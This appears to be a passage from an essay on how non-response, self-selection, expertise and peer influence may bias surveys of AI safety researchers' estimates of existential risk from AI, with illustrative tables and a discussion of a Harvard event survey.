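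Non-response distorts results more when people's reasons for not responding are related to what the survey measures. Americans who do volunteer work are more willing to answer surveys, so surveys with low response rates tend to overestimate volunteering. Standard statistical adjustments can't correct this, because volunteers are more willing to respond even within the same demographic group.

*The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* sets out a theory that predicts non-response errors whenever a survey's topic influences the decision to take part. Nearly everyone on Bensinger's list worked on AI risk, so few can have found the topic dull. But his survey had "existential risk" in its title, and a researcher who thought an existential catastrophe unlikely may have been less eager to answer.

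The organiser can also influence who replies. *Support for the Survey Sponsor and Nonresponse Bias* describes an experiment on people whose support for the March of Dimes, an American charity, was already known. Some received a survey naming the charity as its sponsor, and others received one naming the University of Michigan. Supporters of the charity were more likely to respond in both groups, but the bias was larger when the survey named the charity. A university might therefore reach a more representative group of safety researchers than an employee of MIRI, though some bias would probably remain.

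In Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, people who had about ten days to reply responded at almost the same rate as those who had three weeks. This suggests that a shortage of time explains few of the missing answers, but it isn't evidence of what the people who didn't reply thought.

MIRI staff made up 15% of the recipients and a slightly larger share of the respondents who named an affiliation. Weighting their answers at 15% lowers the mean for Question 2 among those respondents from about 37% to 35%. A higher response rate at MIRI, whose staff were the most worried, therefore had little effect, unless many more of them were among the people who named no affiliation. Weighting can't correct for worried people within each organisation being more likely to reply, which is the same problem as with volunteers.

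People who gave high probabilities also wrote more substantive comments, which is the most troubling sign of non-response bias. If worried people put more effort into the survey, less worried people may have been more likely to ignore it. The pattern could also arise without any such bias, if someone who answers 90% feels a greater need to explain the answer than someone who answers 10%. The published means are probably somewhat higher than they would have been if everyone Bensinger contacted had responded, but this evidence can't show by how much.

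It would be much better to ask a random sample of the non-respondents, as survey researchers often do. US government agencies have to analyse non-response bias when they expect a response rate below 80%, and neither survey came near that rate. In a field this small, a follow-up would take little effort. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, 20 randomly chosen non-respondents would be enough to estimate the mean with a standard error of about 6 points, provided nearly all of them replied.

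### Why selection could exaggerate the danger

*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* suggests that some recipients of earlier surveys of AI experts may have thought the whole issue was stupid and never replied. Few such people work in AI safety, so a survey of safety researchers would miss most of them even with a 100% response rate.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes the same mechanism in forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. People's forecasts depend partly on what they know about AI and partly on other factors, such as general optimism. Those who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field, so forecasts from people in the field will tend to be too early. In one collection of predictions, the median person working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that area. AI Impacts acknowledges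 that greater expertise could also explain the difference.

Nobody has to reason badly for this to happen. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out that a field's views can be biased even if forecasters err equally often in both directions, as long as only those at one end join. Suppose 1,000 people read the same arguments about AI, form different estimates of the risk, and join the field with a probability equal to their estimate:

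| Estimate of the risk | People who read the arguments | People who join |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 200 | 2 |
| 5% | 200 | 10 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 152 |
| Mean estimate | 15% | 28% |

The 152 people who join have a mean estimate of 28%, nearly twice the original group's, although they have no extra information.

Selection continues after people enter the field. Organisations attract staff who agree with their founders, as a reader said of Conjecture. In the 2021 survey, every respondent who named MIRI gave a higher probability on Question 2 than anyone who named another organisation. Greater knowledge can hardly explain this, since researchers at the other organisations had access to the same arguments. Either people chose employers who shared their views or colleagues persuaded one another. People who decide that the danger is small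 also have a reason to leave the field, and will then be missing from the next survey.

Some sceptics add that safety researchers have an incentive to exaggerate, because their jobs and status depend on the risk being high. This incentive is a poor explanation of why people enter the field, since there are much easier ways to become rich or famous. It more plausibly explains why people already in the field are slow to lower their estimates.

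Selection also makes the community look more united than a wider group would be. People who worry about AI's present harms but think AGI is far away often call themselves AI ethicists. Few of them would attend an event such as the Summit, whose organisers acknowledged selecting for certain beliefs.

### What safety researchers may know

A field can reasonably consist of people who were worried before they joined. Suppose a geologist finds signs that a volcano is about to erupt and gives up her other work to study it. She was alarmed before she specialized in that volcano, but she was alarmed by evidence, so her earlier alarm is no reason to ignore her warning. If people join AI safety for a similar reason, their decision to join is a sign that the arguments are good.

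Safety researchers have also spent far longer than most people considering whether humans could lose control of AI. A machine learning researcher may know more about how the systems work but have spent only a few minutes on that question. The least concerned respondents in Field's survey were the least familiar with AI safety ideas, as one would expect if knowing the arguments leads to concern.

Some evidence suggests that safety researchers are somewhat willing to revise the beliefs they brought to the field. Most respondents to the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues reported that they had become less inclined to expect the Superintelligence scenario, the best known in the field. This evidence depends on respondents remembering their earlier views correctly.

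The argument from expertise has a serious weakness, however. People usually trust experts because their judgments have been tested. A doctor finds out whether her patients recover, but no one has had comparable feedback on predictions of existential catastrophe. AI experts also disagree with each other. Field cites two prominent AI researchers: Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of such a catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who believes it is effectively zero. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, months of discussion hardly moved the superforecasters, which is evidence that specialists do not have decisive arguments that others have yet to hear.

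Selection also affects the groups that safety researchers are compared with. A forecaster or machine learning researcher who becomes very worried may move into AI safety, which lowers the average level of worry in their old profession. In the example above, the mean among the 848 people who stay out falls from 15% to 13%. The change is small because so many people stay out, but it widens the gap between the two groups a little more.

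### How to separate selection from expertise

Specialists may give high estimates because people who were already worried are more likely to enter the field, or because studying the risk raised their estimates. A single survey can't show which explanation is right, because the estimates would be high either way. Pressure or persuasion by colleagues is a third possibility.

| Explanation | Estimates before entering the field | Estimates after entering |
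| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | Higher than those of similar people who do not enter | Little change |
| Expertise | Similar to those of people who do not enter | Rise with study of the arguments, wherever people work |
| Influence of colleagues | Similar to those of people who do not enter | Move towards the views of the particular organisation |

Someone could ask students who apply to AI safety programmes for their estimates, then ask them again every year, whether or not they get in. Some would stop replying, but the National Research Council notes that researchers can use people's earlier answers to see how those who drop out of a survey differ from those who stay.

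Even if applicants gave high estimates before entering the field, this would not prove bias, because they may have already studied the arguments. The first survey would therefore have to reach people before they had read much about AI risk, for example in an introductory computer science course.

A programme with more good applicants than places could also choose among them by lottery. Winners and losers would be alike on average, so any difference in their answers a year later would come from the programme. If answers had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, each group would need roughly 100 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points. The organisers could give a third group the same reading to do alone, to separate the effect of study from the influence of colleagues.

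### The Harvard audience

Nobody seems to have run such a study, but a survey at Harvard University recorded people's views before and after an evening event on 11 March 2026. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

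*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports surveys of the audience at a public talk. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. Before the talk, the median estimate of the risk among these 89 was in the 40–60% range, and the mean was 50.5%.

This audience was more worried than the leaders of the safety community who answered the Summit survey a month earlier, whose mean was 34%. But only ten of the 89 described their previous exposure to the arguments as "expert level", and how much people had heard about AI risk did not correlate significantly with their estimates before the event. It is therefore much more likely that the title of the talk attracted people who were already worried than that deeper knowledge caused the high figure.

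Part of the gap may come from the question's premise that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded. Non-response within the audience can't explain the whole gap. Even if everyone outside the group of 89 would have answered 0%, the mean for all 180 would have been 25%, still above the 16.2% mean among machine learning authors in 2023.

After the event, the mean rose to 56.9%. The people who knew least about the subject changed their answers most:

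| Previous exposure | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern could arise because newcomers learned something the others already knew, or because newcomers are easier to sway. They answered the same question again just after a persuasive speaker had argued for a high estimate, so some may have felt they ought to raise theirs. The experts' average fell only because two people lowered their answers, which is too few to mean much.

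The 6-point average change is small next to the 34-point gap between this audience and the machine learning authors. The comparison shows that a group can have very high estimates without much expertise, but it can't show how much safety researchers learn on the job, because an hour of argument is a poor substitute for years of research.

### Public and anonymous estimates

The people who publish their estimates are another self-selected group. Michael Aird was surprised that most of their estimates were lower than Bensinger's survey results. Carlsmith, Toby Ord, Paul Christiano and Aird himself gave lower figures, while Buck Shlegeris and Jaan Tallinn gave higher ones. Some estimates covered only part of the risk. Carlsmith's stopped at 2070, for example, and Christiano's covered one type of alignment failure. Aird did not think these differences in scope were large enough to explain the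 gap.

Besides the fear of sounding like a crank or starting a panic, Bensinger suggested other reasons optimists might publish more often than pessimists. So few people had published estimates that chance could matter a lot, and if the first person to publish happened to be an optimist, other optimists might have found it easier to follow. Most people assume the world will carry on roughly as it is, so a pessimist has to answer more objections and may not want the extra work. People who trust society to handle AI well may also trust it to handle a public debate well, and so expect more good to come from speaking up.

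Aird objected that earlier anonymous surveys had not produced such high figures. He thought that dismissing those surveys as noise and still blaming public pressure for the rest of the gap looked like adjusting the theory to fit the result. His objection is strongest for the 2020 survey, which promised respondents confidentiality and still had a median of only 10%. Bensinger could see the names of at least some of his respondents, which made his survey in one way less private, yet its figures were higher, so anonymity alone can't explain them.

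Social pressure could still matter, because its direction depends on the audience. A researcher who wants to be taken seriously by academics or government officials has a reason to give a low figure. But many people who follow such estimates already think existential risk is important, and a high figure confirms their concern. So no single correction will turn public estimates into private ones. An organiser could measure the effect by telling a random half of respondents that their answers would be published under their names, though some of them would probably refuse to answer.

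### Unstable and shared opinions

Many respondents to both surveys had little confidence in their numbers. If people's answers vary at random from day to day, most of this variation cancels out in the average of a large group. It cancels less well near 0%, because someone whose considered view is 2% might sometimes answer 12% but can't answer −8%. This variation may therefore raise low estimates a little on average, and lower very high ones.

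Influence among colleagues is a bigger problem, because errors that people share do not cancel. Suppose five researchers each work out an estimate alone and then move halfway towards somebody else's view:

| Researcher | Own reasoning | After moving halfway to the group's mean | After moving halfway to E's view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2% | 14% | 41% |
| B | 5% | 15% | 43% |
| C | 10% | 18% | 45% |
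| D | 30% | 28% | 55% |
| E | 80% | 53% | 80% |
| Mean | 25% | 25% | 53% |

If researchers move their answers towards the average, the answers get closer together but the mean stays the same. If everyone defers to E, perhaps because E is famous, the mean doubles even though nobody has found new evidence. Researchers can also be wrong about what their colleagues think, as AE Studio found in 2024, and may then defer to a consensus that doesn't exist.

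For a reader who only wants to know what the community believes, it doesn't matter how people came to hold their opinions. For a reader who wants evidence about the risk, it matters a great deal. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, then n answers contain as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent answers. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 43 answers from 2021 are worth about eight independent ones, and the 75 from 2020 about nine. However many people an organiser adds, the total can never exceed ten. The true correlation is unknown, but among people who read the same essays and often share an office it is unlikely to be zero.

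One reader of Bensinger's results proposed asking respondents for two estimates, one based on their own reasoning and one that also takes other people's opinions into account. The reader expected the second set of estimates to be closer together. If so, the difference in spread would roughly show how much respondents defer to each other, and the first set would be better evidence about the risk. Some shared influence would remain, because people can't easily tell which of their arguments they absorbed from colleagues.
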